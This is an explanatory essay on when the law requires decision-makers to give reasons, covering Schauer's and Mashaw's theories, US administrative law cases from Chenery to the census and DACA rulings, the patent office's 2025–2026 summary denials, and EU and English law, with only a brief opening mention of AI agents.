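# When the law requires a decision-maker to give reasons, and whether its criteria would work for AI agents

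## What is a duty to give reasons, and what is it for?

A duty to give reasons is a legal obligation on a decision-maker to state why they made a particular decision. Agencies, lenders, employers and judges have this duty in some circumstances, but no legal system applies it to every decision. *The Declaration of Independence as Kindling the American Culture of Reason-Giving* (Kochan, 2026) notes that in the United States the legislature, the judiciary and, for the most part, the President have no legal mandate to give reasons, though they often do so by custom. Elsewhere, whether the duty applies depends on who is deciding, what they are deciding, and which body of law governs the decision. The same question now arises for AI agents, which are AI systems that take actions such as buying, sending or refusing things with little step-by-step direction.

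The law requires reasons for some decisions but not others, as four unexplained refusals illustrate. A bank rejects a loan application. The US Patent and Trademark Office declines to review a patent that a rival manufacturer thinks is invalid. The US Supreme Court refuses to hear an appeal. The trustees of a family trust, who may choose which relatives to pay, refuse a grandson's request for money.

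American law entitles the loan applicant to the bank's main reasons. The litigant gets a single line saying that the Court has denied the petition. In the term that began in October 2006, the Court received 8,922 requests for review and decided 73 cases with full opinions, according to Frederick Schauer's *Thinking Like a Lawyer* (2009). The grandson may get no reasons, since trust law has traditionally let trustees keep private their reasons for using a discretion. The manufacturer's position is less clear, because Congress has barred appeals from the Patent Office's refusal and lawyers dispute how much the office has to explain. These answers would be hard to predict from how much each person stands to lose.

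### Reasons, notice, hearings and documents

Lawyers often encounter the duty to give reasons as one of several procedural protections. In *Reasoned Administration*, an essay comparing American and European administrative law, Mashaw (2007) reproduces the American judge Henry Friendly's well-known list of eleven features that might make an administrative hearing fair. The list has separate entries for notice of the proposed action and its grounds, the chance to argue against the action, the right to know the opposing evidence, and a statement of reasons for the decision. The article on good administration in the European Union's Charter of Fundamental Rights also lists separately the right to be heard, the right to see one's file, and the administration's obligation to give reasons.

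Suppose a city proposes to suspend a taxi driver's licence. The driver gets notice of what the city alleges, a hearing at which to answer, and access to the file, which shows who complained and what they wrote. Once the licence is suspended, the driver may still not know which complaint the city believed or why it thought a warning would not be enough. Only a statement of reasons would explain that. A person can also be entitled to reasons without having had a hearing, as the loan applicant is.

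Having reasons is also different from giving them. Trustees who need not explain their decisions must still act in good faith and for proper purposes, so the law expects them to have reasons. A duty to give reasons requires decision-makers to state them as well, and much of the argument over the duty is about what stating them adds.

Lawyers ask three questions about any duty to give reasons: what fact or legal condition triggers it, what the statement of reasons must contain, and what happens when the reasons are missing or insufficient. The answers to these questions vary independently.

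An adequate reason usually has two parts, a standard and the facts that bring the case under it. The American Declaration of Independence, as Kochan reads it, is a useful model. It first sets out the conditions that would justify a people in leaving its sovereign, then lists facts to prove that those conditions hold. "Your income is too low for a loan of this size" gives both parts briefly, while "Your application did not meet our criteria" gives neither. The law rarely requires a full account of the decision-maker's thinking. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), a case about welfare payments, the US Supreme Court said the decision-maker should state the reasons and the evidence relied on, but need not write a full opinion. The European Ombudsman's code of good administrative behaviour, which Mashaw also describes, rules out vague grounds. Where a decision affects many people in the same way, the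 code lets officials send a standard explanation and give a detailed one to anyone who asks.

The consequences of giving inadequate reasons vary just as widely. American courts routinely send regulations back to agencies whose explanations fall short. Other duties rest on what Mashaw calls "soft law": internal codes, audit bodies and ombudsmen, which can criticise an office but usually cannot reverse its decisions. A person may therefore have a clear right to reasons but little recourse when those reasons are bad.

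### What reasons are meant to do

A much-quoted English list of the benefits of giving reasons comes from a dispute over dental research. In December 1992 the Universities Funding Council rated the Institute of Dental Surgery, a postgraduate college of the University of London, at 2 on a five-point scale. The rating directly affected the college's grant, and the council gave no reasons for it. In *R v Higher Education Funding Council, ex parte Institute of Dental Surgery* (1993), the college asked the High Court to quash the rating and order an explanation. The court found no ground for requiring the council to explain itself, according to *Reasons*, a student guide to the case law from Oxford University Press. But Mr Justice Sedley set out what reasons can achieve, in a passage that the New Law Journal reprints. They may concentrate the decision-maker's mind on the right questions and show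 the recipient that this has happened. They may also show how the decision-maker reached the result, or alert the recipient to a flaw worth taking to court.

Having to give reasons is said to concentrate the mind, and so to improve decisions. Someone who knows they will have to explain a decision has a motive to check the facts and to drop grounds that would look bad on paper. Judges speak of a ruling that "will not write", meaning that a conclusion seemed sound until they tried to justify it. Schauer infers from the phrase that the judge had an outcome in mind before finding the legal support for it. He reports a widely held view, associated with the American Legal Realists, that opinions mostly supply the best legal backing for results reached in other ways. The two readings are compatible, because having to compose a justification afterwards can still stop a decision that nobody can justify,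 even if the justification is a poor record of why the person made the decision.

How much giving reasons improves decisions is an empirical question. Katz and Zamir (2025), in *Law, Justice and Reason-Giving*, found several studies of whether writing reasons protects judges from cognitive biases, but none of whether it affects their readiness to depart from a formal rule that gives an unfair result. They designed four experiments to test this. Mathilde Cohen, who studied French immigration courts, doubts that giving reasons can be relied on to secure any particular value. In her account, how far reasons empower the people who receive them depends on how the decision-makers see the task, and the social make-up of the court shapes how they see it.

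Reasons also help the person affected by the decision. A loan applicant who learns that the bank relied on an unpaid debt can point out that the debt belongs to someone else, or can pay it and apply again. In *Heylens* (1987), a case about a worker's right to move between member states, the European Court of Justice similarly held that the worker must be able to decide with full knowledge of the facts whether going to court is worthwhile. The judges who hear the challenge also need the reasons, because it is difficult to test the legality of a decision without knowing its basis.

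Mashaw explains why the law has to compel this kind of explanation. Officials already have motives to explain themselves to superiors, legislators and courts, who can make life unpleasant for them, and to colleagues whose cooperation they need. They have much less motive to explain themselves to a private citizen, because the citizen depends on them. Legislators and courts may still order officials to give the citizen reasons, since the citizen has the interest and local knowledge to notice a mistake and complain. On this account, the individual's right to reasons is partly a way for legislators and courts to monitor officials.

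### Schauer on generality and commitment

Reasons can also guide later cases, and Schauer's article "Giving Reasons" (1995), whose argument he restates in *Thinking Like a Lawyer*, has become the standard account of how. He starts from ordinary speech, where a reason is almost always more general than the decision it supports. Someone who says they are carrying an umbrella because rain is forecast implies that a forecast of rain is a reason to carry one on other days too. When the California Supreme Court held that a landowner's sand pile was not an "attractive nuisance" (a hazard that draws children in, for which an owner may be liable), it explained the result by what is true of sand piles in general, so the explanation covered every other sand pile in the state.

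A reason can in turn be justified by a broader reason. In *Griswold v. Connecticut* (1965), the US Supreme Court struck down one state's law against contraceptives. Its reason applied to all such laws, and the reason behind that was that these laws restrict privacy. Lawyers could then invoke privacy in cases that had nothing to do with contraception.

Schauer then argues that stating a general reason commits the person who states it. If I tell a friend that I give to one charity because it feeds starving children, the friend may fairly ask about a second charity that does the same. I can refuse to give to the second, but I now owe some explanation of how it differs. Schauer compares this to promising, because the statement invites others to rely on it, and it is wrong to invite reliance and then go back on what was said. A court that gives a general reason has therefore partly decided future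 cases whose facts it cannot foresee, and a broader reason covers more of them.

Schauer calls the commitment created by giving a reason presumptive, and his own examples show that it can be overridden. In *Shelley v. Kraemer* (1948), the Supreme Court refused to let courts enforce property covenants that excluded buyers by race, reasoning that judicial enforcement turns private discrimination into action by the state. Taken literally, that reason would have applied to every will, contract and trespass claim with a racial motive behind it, but the Court did not extend it that far. *Resource Allocation and the Duty to Give Reasons* (Stanton-Ife, 2006) concludes that Schauer overstates what giving a reason commits one to. This objection has some merit. A doctor who prescribes a statin because of high cholesterol is committed to treating high cholesterol as a consideration in the next case,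 but may still decide against the drug because of something else in the patient's history. The doctor then has a duty to point to that other factor.

Even that weaker commitment depends on an audience that can compare cases. Courts publish their opinions, and lawyers search them for anything useful. A bank's customers normally don't see each other's letters, so the bank can contradict itself without anyone noticing unless a regulator collects them. Schauer's argument explains what an honest reason-giver commits to, but it does much less to show that a private decision-maker will be held to that commitment.

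### Mashaw on respect and legitimacy

Most of the purposes so far treat reasons as a means to something else, and Mashaw finds that both American and European law justify the duty almost entirely in this way. A right to reasons depends on a right to a hearing or on the needs of a reviewing court. He calls such a right parasitic. Where there is no hearing and no review, people tend not to get reasons either. In the United States, for example, people who want an agency to enforce the law against somebody else often have no right to a hearing or judicial review, so they have no right to be told why the agency did nothing.

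Mashaw wants a deeper foundation for the duty and offers two arguments. The first is that elections give unelected officials only a thin mandate, because legislatures leave them so much discretion. Drawing on the sociologist Max Weber, he argues that their power is acceptable because they promise to use it on the basis of knowledge, and that their explanations are the only evidence that they have used any. Second, he argues that coercing people without explanation treats them as objects of state power. Giving them an explanation respects their ability to assess it, and to accept a decision as reasonable while disagreeing with it. Mashaw concludes that the right to reasons should be fundamental and extend beyond hearings and judicial review, even if courts can enforce only some of it.

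Stanton-Ife also thinks that respect for citizens is the strongest argument for a duty to give reasons. He discusses the English "Child B" litigation of 1995, which was about the allocation of scarce medical resources. The judge at first instance said that in matters of life and death a health authority must do more than "toll the bell of tight resources" and must explain its system of priorities. The Court of Appeal overturned the ruling. An explanation would have had value for the family whether or not they won an appeal, even though it would not have created more money.

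Mashaw's argument is about public administration. A bank or a trustee has no democratic mandate to defend, so the part about expertise and elections does not apply to either. The part about respect might, but applying it would require distinguishing private decisions that treat a person as an object from those in which one party just declines to deal with another, and Mashaw does not do this.

### What reasons cost

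Giving reasons takes time. Trial judges rule on objections all day with a single word, "sustained" or "overruled", and Schauer observes that trials would come to a standstill if each ruling needed an explanation. Zamir (2024), in *With no reason*, thinks the burden on courts is heavy enough that the parties to a civil case should be able to agree, with the court's approval, to a judgment without reasons.

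Justice Thurgood Marshall answered complaints of this kind in a 1972 dissent about a state university teacher, writing that "it is not burdensome to give reasons when reasons exist." Mashaw quotes the line with approval, and it is a good answer to an official who would rather not take the trouble. But it doesn't account for reasons that a decision-maker has and can't put into words. Mr Justice Sedley's list of drawbacks in the dental case includes value judgments that are sometimes "inexpressible", and a panel of academics grading research may well make judgments like that. So may a judge deciding which of two witnesses to believe. *Within the Sound of Silence* (2025), an article in the *Cambridge Law Review*, argues that having to put an assessment of credibility into words can distort it.

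A duty to give reasons can also make decision-makers less candid. Members of a panel may agree on a result for different reasons, and a joint statement then requires, as Sedley put it, an appearance of unanimity where there is none. Juries avoid this problem by giving no reasons. Twelve people would struggle to agree on a common set, and the theory of the jury, like that of the secret ballot, normally keeps their reasons from outside inspection. Where reasons are compulsory, decision-makers have an incentive to publish the ones that will survive scrutiny, whether or not those reasons led to the decision.

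Some reasons are harmful to disclose. Telling a suspected foreign agent why the government is watching him would defeat the surveillance, and describing exactly which pattern of payments triggered a bank's fraud checks would help other fraudsters avoid them. In such cases, the decision-maker can sometimes give its reasons privately to a court or overseer, which preserves a check on the decision but does little for the person affected.

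Giving reasons can also lead to litigation. A statement of reasons can alert someone to a real flaw in a decision, but those whom Sedley called "the captious" may also search it for previously unsuspected grounds of challenge. Decision-makers who expect this may write longer, less informative reasons to protect themselves. Stanton-Ife favours a duty to give reasons in health care, but concedes a serious danger that legalism could hamstring the people allocating treatment, and leaves it to judges and lawyers to avoid this.

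The last drawback follows from Schauer's argument. If giving reasons binds decision-makers, some will prefer not to give them, and they may be right. *Within the Sound of Silence* argues this for hard disputes, where a court may need to settle the case without creating a bad precedent, and gives *Bush v. Gore*, which ended the 2000 presidential election dispute, as an example. A court can also bind itself less by giving narrow reasons tied closely to the facts, but these tell everyone else less about how it will decide future cases.

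## When must a US government agency explain a decision?

The Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 sets the rules for how most federal agencies make decisions and how courts review them. It has separate requirements to give reasons for denying a request, issuing a regulation and ruling after a formal hearing, but no section requires reasons for every decision. Courts then added a broader duty to explain, because judges can't review a decision properly without knowing why the agency made it. This duty is hard to enforce where Congress has barred courts from reviewing a decision, as companies that challenge patents have found since October 2025.

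### What the Act requires

Under section 555(e), an agency that denies a written application, petition or other request made in connection with one of its proceedings must promptly notify the person who made it and include "a brief statement of the grounds for denial". The agency may leave out the grounds when it is affirming an earlier denial or when the denial is self-explanatory. A refusal because the form arrived a month after a fixed deadline is probably self-explanatory. The section doesn't cover approvals, so it doesn't require an agency that grants a licence to explain the decision to a competitor who opposed it.

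The statement can be brief. In *Camp v. Pitts* (1973), the Comptroller of the Currency, who charters national banks, had refused to charter a new bank and explained in a short letter that there was too little local need for it. The Supreme Court called this explanation curt but accepted it because it gave the reason that decided the matter. A bare conclusion, however, is not enough. In *Tourus Records v. DEA* (2001), the Drug Enforcement Administration had told a claimant that an affidavit of poverty was "not adequately supported". The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, said that this was a conclusion and not reasoning.

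Section 553(c) requires an agency to include in its regulations "a concise general statement of their basis and purpose", written after it considers the public's comments. Congress exempted several kinds of rule, including interpretations of existing law, internal procedures and general statements of policy. Despite the word "concise", the statement for a major regulation can run to hundreds of pages because courts expect agencies to answer every significant objection.

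The most demanding provision is section 557(c). It applies when another statute requires the agency to decide "on the record" after a hearing, as when the National Labor Relations Board tries an employer for an unfair labour practice. The decision must then include findings and conclusions, with the reasons for them, on every material issue of fact, law or discretion.

These provisions leave a large gap. Most agency decisions involve no formal hearing, and many are neither regulations nor denials of a request. When an official approves money for a road, for example, the Act does not expressly require reasons. Constitutional due process sometimes fills the gap for a person who stands to lose property or liberty, but judicial review has done more to fill it.

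### How review widened the duty

Section 706 of the Act requires courts to set aside agency action that is "arbitrary, capricious, an abuse of discretion, or otherwise not in accordance with law". The section does not mention explanations, but the Supreme Court said in *Pension Benefit Guaranty Corporation v. LTV* (1990) that it requires an agency to do whatever it takes to give an explanation that lets a court assess the agency's rationale at the time of the decision. The Court also said that judges may not impose hearings or other procedures that the Act leaves out.

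The rule about timing is older than the Act. In the late 1930s, the managers of a utility holding company bought preferred shares in it while they were reorganising it. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) refused to let them exchange those shares for stock in the new company on the same terms as other holders. It based this order on court decisions about the duties of fiduciaries, people legally bound to act in someone else's interest. In *SEC v. Chenery* (1943), the Supreme Court found that those decisions did not forbid the purchases. The SEC's lawyers argued that its experience with reorganisations justified the order anyway. The Court refused to consider this argument because the SEC had not relied on that experience when it made the order.

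An appeals court will usually uphold a trial judge who reached the right result for the wrong reason. Courts don't do this for agencies, because Congress gave the choice to the agency, and a court that supplied a better reason would be making the choice itself. In the managers' case, the SEC imposed the same terms again, this time on the basis of its experience and the statute's standards, and the Court upheld them in 1947.

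In *Citizens to Preserve Overton Park v. Volpe* (1971), the Supreme Court applied similar thinking to a decision that came with no explanation. John Volpe, the Secretary of Transportation, had approved federal money for a six-lane highway through a Memphis park. The statute barred such funding unless there was "no feasible and prudent alternative". Volpe made no formal findings, and the government defended him with affidavits that officials had written for the lawsuit. The Court held that the law did not require formal findings, but that judges had to review the full record that was before Volpe when he decided. The affidavits could not replace that record because they were after-the-fact rationales. If the record did not disclose his grounds, the trial court could call the officials to testify, which gave officials a strong practical motive to write down their reasons at the time of a decision.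 When the matter went back to Volpe, he could not conclude that there was no alternative, and the highway never went through the park.

### The airbag case

The leading case on what the explanation must contain is *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983). In 1977 the Department of Transportation had ordered carmakers to fit new cars with "passive restraints", which protect people without any action on their part. Carmakers could choose either airbags or automatic seat belts. The department expected the rule to prevent about 12,000 deaths a year, assuming that about 60% of new cars would have airbags. By 1981 carmakers were planning to put automatic belts in about 99% of new cars, and people could unhook most of these belts and leave them unhooked. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the department's road safety agency, decided that it could no longer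 predict much benefit from the rule, which would cost about $1 billion, and rescinded it before it took effect.

The Supreme Court held that an agency must justify revoking a rule under the ordinary test, because revocation is a change of course. It rejected the car industry's argument that courts should treat revoking a rule as leniently as declining to make one. The agency must examine the relevant data and state a "rational connection between the facts found and the choice made". It fails the test if it relies on factors that Congress did not want it to consider, ignores an important aspect of the problem, contradicts its own evidence, or reaches a conclusion too implausible to attribute to expertise or a difference of view.

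The agency had found that people might unhook detachable belts. The Court said that even if everyone did, that would only be a reason to stop accepting detachable belts as a way of complying. It was no reason to give up on airbags, which nobody has to fasten and which the agency itself considered effective. The agency had not discussed the obvious alternative of keeping the rule and requiring airbags. In court, the rule's opponents raised the difficulty of fitting airbags in small cars and the likely public reaction. These may have been good points, but the agency had not made them, so under *Chenery* they did not count. All nine justices agreed on this part of the decision.

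Five justices also rejected the agency's explanation about the belts. The agency considered the evidence too uncertain to show that automatic belts would get many more people to wear belts. The Court accepted that agencies often have to act under uncertainty, but said they must still reason from the evidence they have. A detachable automatic belt keeps working until someone unhooks it, while an ordinary belt has to be fastened on every trip, so inertia favours use of the automatic belt. Between 20% and 50% of motorists already wore belts some of the time, and the agency had not considered whether inertia would keep those people belted. The other four justices thought the agency's explanation of this point was adequate. Justice Rehnquist wrote for them that a new administration is entitled to reassess a programme's costs and benefits in the light of its own philosophy.

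The Court sent the question back to the agency without requiring anyone to install airbags, and in 1984 the department issued a new passive-restraint rule. Rehnquist's point has survived in part, since agencies may change policy for political reasons as long as they can connect the new choice to the facts.

### Contrived reasons, late reasons and changes of position

Under *State Farm*, courts check whether an agency's stated reason supports its decision. In *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019), the Supreme Court also asked whether the stated reason was the real one. Wilbur Ross, the Secretary of Commerce, had decided that the 2020 census would ask people whether they were citizens. He said that the Justice Department had requested the data to help it enforce the Voting Rights Act. But internal documents and testimony showed that Ross had wanted the question since soon after taking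 office, and that his staff had gone from agency to agency looking for one that would request the question.

A majority of the Court held that the evidence before Ross could reasonably support adding the question. A different majority nevertheless sent the decision back because his only stated reason appeared contrived. Chief Justice Roberts, the one justice in both majorities, wrote that the law requires agencies to offer genuine justifications that courts and the public can scrutinise. But he allowed that officials may have unstated motives alongside their stated ones, and may come to a decision with a policy already in mind. Courts ordinarily look only at the agency's own record, and this challenge succeeded because the judges had unusual access to material from outside it. An agency that gave a false but plausible reason would probably not be caught if its staff kept the real one to themselves.

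The Supreme Court applied the timing rule again in *Department of Homeland Security v. Regents of the University of California* (2020). Under DACA, a programme that began in 2012, about 700,000 people who had come to the country illegally as children were protected from deportation and allowed to work. In 2017 Elaine Duke, the acting secretary, ended the programme because the Attorney General had advised that it was unlawful. A trial judge gave the department a chance to explain the decision more fully, and in 2018 Duke's successor, Kirstjen Nielsen, wrote a memorandum with additional policy reasons.

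By five votes to four, the Court refused to consider the new reasons. Nielsen could have made a new decision and given any reasons she liked. Because she chose to defend Duke's decision instead, she could elaborate on Duke's reasons but not add to them. Those reasons were inadequate in the same way as the reasons for the airbag decision. The legal objection concerned work permits and other benefits, but Duke had not considered ending those while keeping the protection from deportation. Nor had she weighed how far people had relied on the programme when they enrolled in courses, started careers or bought homes. Justice Kavanaugh, dissenting, argued that the ban on late reasons should apply to lawyers' arguments in litigation, not to a formal explanation from the head of the department. His objection has some force, because a new decision might have consisted of the same memorandum under a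 different heading. The majority replied that the rule makes agencies accountable for the reasons they act on and spares challengers from having to respond to reasons that keep changing.

The Court applied its rules on changes of position in *FDA v. Wages and White Lion Investments* (2025). The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had refused to authorise flavoured e-cigarette liquids, and their makers complained that it had demanded stronger studies than its earlier guidance suggested. The Court first asked whether the agency had changed its position. An agency that has done so must show that it is aware of the change, give good reasons for the new position, and take account of serious reliance on the old one. It does not have to prove that the new policy is better. The justices unanimously found that the FDA's refusals were consistent enough with its guidance on scientific evidence, which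 had never committed it to accepting weaker studies. The FDA had also called the companies' marketing plans critical but had not read them, and the Court told the appeals court to reconsider whether that error was harmless.

### Decisions committed to agency discretion

All of these cases depended on a court being able to hear them. Section 701(a) of the Act removes judicial review where another statute precludes it or where the action is "committed to agency discretion by law".

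In *Overton Park* the Court read the second exception narrowly, as covering statutes so broad that there is "no law to apply". The parkland statute did give judges law to apply, because they could ask whether another route was feasible and prudent. A brief by US*MADE (2025), a manufacturers' association, and six other business groups contrasts this with *Lincoln v. Vigil* (1993). Congress had given the Indian Health Service a lump sum for the care of Native Americans, and the service moved money from a regional centre to a national programme. The statute did not restrict how the service divided the money, so the Supreme Court had no standard for judging the move.

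Courts also presume that they cannot review an agency's refusal to enforce the law. In *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985), prisoners sentenced to death asked the FDA to stop states from using drugs for executions that it had approved only for other purposes. The FDA declined, and the Supreme Court would not review that choice. The Court reasoned that an agency can't pursue every violation and that a decision not to act resembles a prosecutor's decision not to charge someone. It added that Congress can overcome the presumption by giving the agency guidelines to follow.

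A court can review an agency's decision even when the agency has wide discretion. The business groups' brief describes a D.C. Circuit case about an Environmental Protection Agency directive that barred scientists who held the agency's grants from serving on its advisory committees. The agency could remove committee members at will, but the court still reviewed the directive and found the agency's explanation inadequate.

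Both exceptions are in the part of the Act on judicial review. The duty in section 555(e) to give brief grounds for a denial is in a different part, and the exceptions do not mention it. An agency can therefore owe someone a statement of grounds even when no court will review the decision itself.

### The patent office's summary notices

Since 2012, companies have been able to ask the US Patent and Trademark Office (USPTO) to cancel a patent that it should not have granted, through a procedure called inter partes review. They often do so when the patent's owner has sued them. Section 314 of the patent statute, reproduced in Google's *Appendices* (2026) to a Supreme Court petition, forbids the office's Director to open a review unless the challenger is reasonably likely to defeat at least one of the patent's claims. It doesn't require the Director to open one whenever the challenger passes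 that test. The Director must notify both sides of the decision in writing, but section 314 does not mention reasons. Section 314(d) makes the decision "final and nonappealable".

Panels of the office's Patent Trial and Appeal Board made these decisions for years. In March 2025 the acting Director, Coke Morgan Stewart, took over deciding whether to refuse a review on discretionary grounds, such as how long the patent had been in force. The office still explained its refusals. When it turned down Google's challenge to patents owned by VirtaMove, it gave its reasons in a few paragraphs. It noted in Google's favour that the parallel lawsuit had no trial date, but gave more weight to the patents' age of over 14 years, which it said had created "strong settled expectations", and to Google's failure to show why a review was a good use of the Board's resources.

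Her successor, John Squires, ended the practice for routine cases. From 20 October 2025 he decided every petition himself, in consultation with at least three of the Board's judges, and announced the result in a summary notice. He kept written opinions for new or important issues, and could refer a complicated case to Board members for detailed treatment. In the USPTO's *Notice of Decisions on Institution* (2025), dated 31 October, he denied thirteen petitions, listing their case numbers but giving no grounds. He denied 21 more in the same way a week later, according to *Updates on Director Summary Notices for Decisions on Institution* (Neer, Aggarwal and Jones, 2025).

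The USPTO soon stopped issuing bare lists. On 20 November Squires reissued the first one as the USPTO's *Amended Notice of Decisions on Institution* (2025), which attributed the same thirteen denials to "discretionary considerations". Later notices sorted cases into categories. In its *Notice of Decisions on Institution* (2026), dated 9 January, the USPTO denied 39 petitions on discretionary grounds and eight on the merits, sent 23 on for a review of the merits, and granted eight. It promised a written opinion for only one of the 39 discretionary denials.

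A company can learn from the categories at which stage it lost, but very little about why. In the merits denials, the office repeats the statutory test and says that the challenger failed it. In the discretionary denials, it doesn't even identify a test, though its list of relevant considerations includes the patent's age, the challenger's reliance on expert testimony, and national security. Squires answered that the office had already issued more than 580 decisions under Stewart's process, which gave "substantial guidance" on how he would treat such considerations. This answer has some merit, since later parties can learn from published reasons what matters, as Schauer's account of generality would suggest. But a company can't tell from 580 other decisions which consideration defeated its own petition, or whether the office applied it consistently.

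The Board's earlier refusals show how much a stated reason can help people challenge a decision. In 2020 the Board refused to review a patent that its owner, Fintiv, was asserting against Apple, because it expected the trial in their lawsuit to take place that year. Intel and Google's *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* recounts that the court kept postponing the trial, then ruled for Apple without one in 2023 and, after an appeal, again in 2025. The petition describes scores of similar cases. Had the Board not disclosed that it was relying on predicted trial dates, the companies could not have shown that its predictions were unreliable.

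### Unreviewable and lawful

Companies that could not appeal asked the Court of Appeals for the Federal Circuit, which hears patent cases, for mandamus, an order that compels an official to act. Courts grant it only in extraordinary cases, and the company must show a "clear and indisputable" right to it. The Federal Circuit repeatedly denied these petitions, including three on one day in February 2026 (IPWatchdog, *CAFC Shoots Down Three More Mandamus Petitions Seeking to Curb USPTO Denial*, 2026).

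Stewart withdrew a predecessor's memorandum that limited refusals, then refused eight of Motorola's petitions that the Board had already accepted. In *In re Motorola Solutions* (2025), Motorola argued that she had failed to "offer any reasons for the change". Against most agencies, that would be a strong argument under the rules on changes of position. According to IPWatchdog's *CAFC Denies Mandamus Petitions Seeking Reversal of New USPTO Policy on IPR*, the court held that section 314(d) barred review of this argument because it amounted to a challenge to how the Director used her discretion.

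The Federal Circuit can deny relief without deciding whether the office acted lawfully. In *In re Cambridge Industries USA Inc* (2025), the office had refused to review two patents because they had been in force for nine and seven years. Cambridge argued that nothing in the statute allowed refusals based on a patent's age. The court denied relief, but wrote that "we do not decide whether the PTO's actions are correct" or whether the statute permits this factor. It held only that Cambridge had no clear right to relief, given the limits on review. It took the same approach that day in *In re Sandisk Technologies, Inc* (2025), which also concerned the age of patents. In *In re Tesla, Inc* (2026), it declined to disturb refusals based on an approaching trial.

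Courts can still consider constitutional claims. In the Federal Circuit's *In re Volkswagen Group of America, Inc* (2026), Volkswagen argued that Congress had unlawfully given the Director legislative power by giving him unlimited discretion to refuse reviews. The court rejected this argument on the merits. Citing *Heckler*, it compared refusing a review to a prosecutor's decision not to charge. It also noted that a refusal leaves the challenger's legal rights unchanged, so the company can still attack the patent in its lawsuit. The court held that section 314(d) barred it from reviewing Volkswagen's separate argument that the Director had exceeded his powers under the statute.

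The business groups dispute the comparison with prosecutors because a prosecutor has to investigate and build a case, whereas a patent challenger brings the evidence and the office only has to judge it. Their best argument is that without reasons nobody can detect an improper motive, so constitutional limits become unenforceable too. They also argue that the notices are illegal because agencies must explain even discretionary decisions. This argument is weaker, because the cases they cite involve decisions that courts had the power to review. That fits Mashaw's description of the American right to reasons as parasitic on judicial review.

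The groups filed their brief in support of a petition by Intel and Lenovo, but in that case the office had given a reason. According to the Federal Circuit's *In re Intel Corporation* (2026), the office had explained that a different procedure, in which a patent examiner takes a second look, would be more efficient. The decisions that Motorola, Cambridge, Sandisk, Tesla and Volkswagen challenged came before the summary notices. So none of these rulings establishes that the office may lawfully deny a petition without giving reasons.

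On its face, section 555(e) suggests that the patent office may not deny a request for review without stating its grounds. The request is a written petition, and a later statute overrides the Act's requirements only if it does so expressly. Section 314 requires written notice but doesn't say that the notice may omit the grounds. The office could reply that "discretionary considerations" is a brief statement of grounds, though it would have to explain why it could be less specific than the letter in *Tourus Records*.

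In *Intel v. Squires* (No. 26-73), Intel and Google challenged the office's general policy of refusing reviews because of parallel lawsuits, rather than any individual refusal. They relied on *Regents*, where the Supreme Court had reviewed the end of DACA despite statutes that barred review of particular deportation decisions. The Federal Circuit had held in 2023 that section 314(d) also barred review of the policy's content. In February 2026 it rejected the companies' remaining claim, that the office should have consulted the public first. It held that the policy was a general statement of policy and so exempt from the rulemaking requirements. Crouch (2026) reads this result as removing almost every procedural constraint on the Director.

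On 7 December 2026 the Supreme Court declined to hear the case, though Justices Sotomayor and Kavanaugh would have taken it (BNN Bloomberg, 2026). The same report says the share of petitions the office accepts fell from 65% under Stewart's predecessor, Kathi Vidal, to 37% under Squires. In October the Court had turned away Google's separate petition about the age of patents (Brachmann, 2026, *SCOTUS Heeds SG's Call to Deny Google's Challenge of PTAB Settled Expectations*). Neither refusal is a ruling that the office acted lawfully. A company that demands the grounds for a denial could still argue that it is challenging the notice it received, not the decision that section 314(d) protects. The Federal Circuit has allowed one procedural claim despite section 314(d), the one about consulting the public, but it might well treat a demand for reasons as an attack on the denial itself.

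## Do public bodies in other countries have a general duty to give reasons?

The institutions of the European Union have a general duty to give reasons. Public bodies in England, Canada and Australia have no such duty at common law (the law that judges develop case by case), though statutes require reasons for many particular decisions. English and Canadian judges also require reasons when withholding them would be unfair. English judges have applied this rule to prisoners who wanted to know why they had to serve a certain number of years, and later to people objecting to a football stadium.

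### The European Union's general duty

Article 296 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union provides that legal acts "shall state the reasons on which they are based". It applies to both legislation and individual decisions, so the EU's lawmakers must give reasons for the laws they pass, unlike the US Congress. Article 41(2)(c) of the Charter of Fundamental Rights makes reasons for administrative decisions part of each person's right to good administration. Someone who challenges an EU decision can therefore argue about whether the reasons were good enough, without first having to show that fairness called for reasons in their case.

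In *Germany v Commission* (1963), Germany had asked to import 450,000 hectolitres of wine at a reduced duty for distilling. The European Commission, the EU's executive, allowed 100,000 and said that "information collected" showed ample production within the Community. The Court of Justice annulled the refusal because the Commission had not indicated, even briefly, what that information was. The Court said that reasons let the parties defend their rights, let judges supervise the Commission, and let governments and citizens see how it applies the Treaty. In later cases the Court has held that how much detail is needed depends on the measure and its context, and that an institution must normally give its reasons with the decision. The institution can't give them for the first time in court, a rule similar to the American one in *Chenery*.

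The EU's General Court applied similar reasoning in *Stevi and The New York Times v Commission* (2025). A journalist had asked for text messages between the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, and the head of Pfizer, and the Commission replied that it held no such documents. The court annulled the refusal because the Commission had not credibly explained where it had looked or whether someone had deleted the messages.

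Article 41 applies to the EU's own institutions, and each country has its own rules for its officials. Germany's Administrative Procedure Act generally requires reasons for written decisions but lists exceptions. For example, an authority need not explain a decision that gives an applicant what they asked for, unless it interferes with someone else's rights. English courts have had to work out for themselves whether decisions of that kind require reasons.

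### A prisoner's sentence and a college's rating

The leading English case is the House of Lords' *R v Secretary of State for the Home Department, ex p. Doody* (1993). Four men were serving mandatory life sentences for murder. The Home Secretary, the minister then responsible for prisons, decided how many years each man should serve as punishment before the authorities considered whether it was safe to release him. The trial judge and the Lord Chief Justice advised the Home Secretary, who did not have to follow their advice. The prisoners worked out their terms, which included 11, 12 and 15 years, from the dates set for their first parole reviews, but nobody told them the reasons for those terms.

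Lord Mustill, with whom the other judges agreed, accepted that there was no general duty to give reasons, but thought it unfair to withhold them in this case. Nothing in the murderer's life mattered more than the length of his term, and other prisoners heard a judge explain theirs. Lord Mustill wrote of the murderer's position, "The distant oracle has spoken, and that is that." His second, separate ground was that courts could review the Home Secretary's decision, but a prisoner who knew only his crime and his term had almost no way to tell whether it was mistaken.

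The Home Secretary argued that a prisoner could infer the reasons from the facts of his own offence. Lord Mustill pointed out that ministers often disagreed with the judges about the right term. The ministers either knew something the judges did not or were approaching the task differently, and the prisoner could only guess which.

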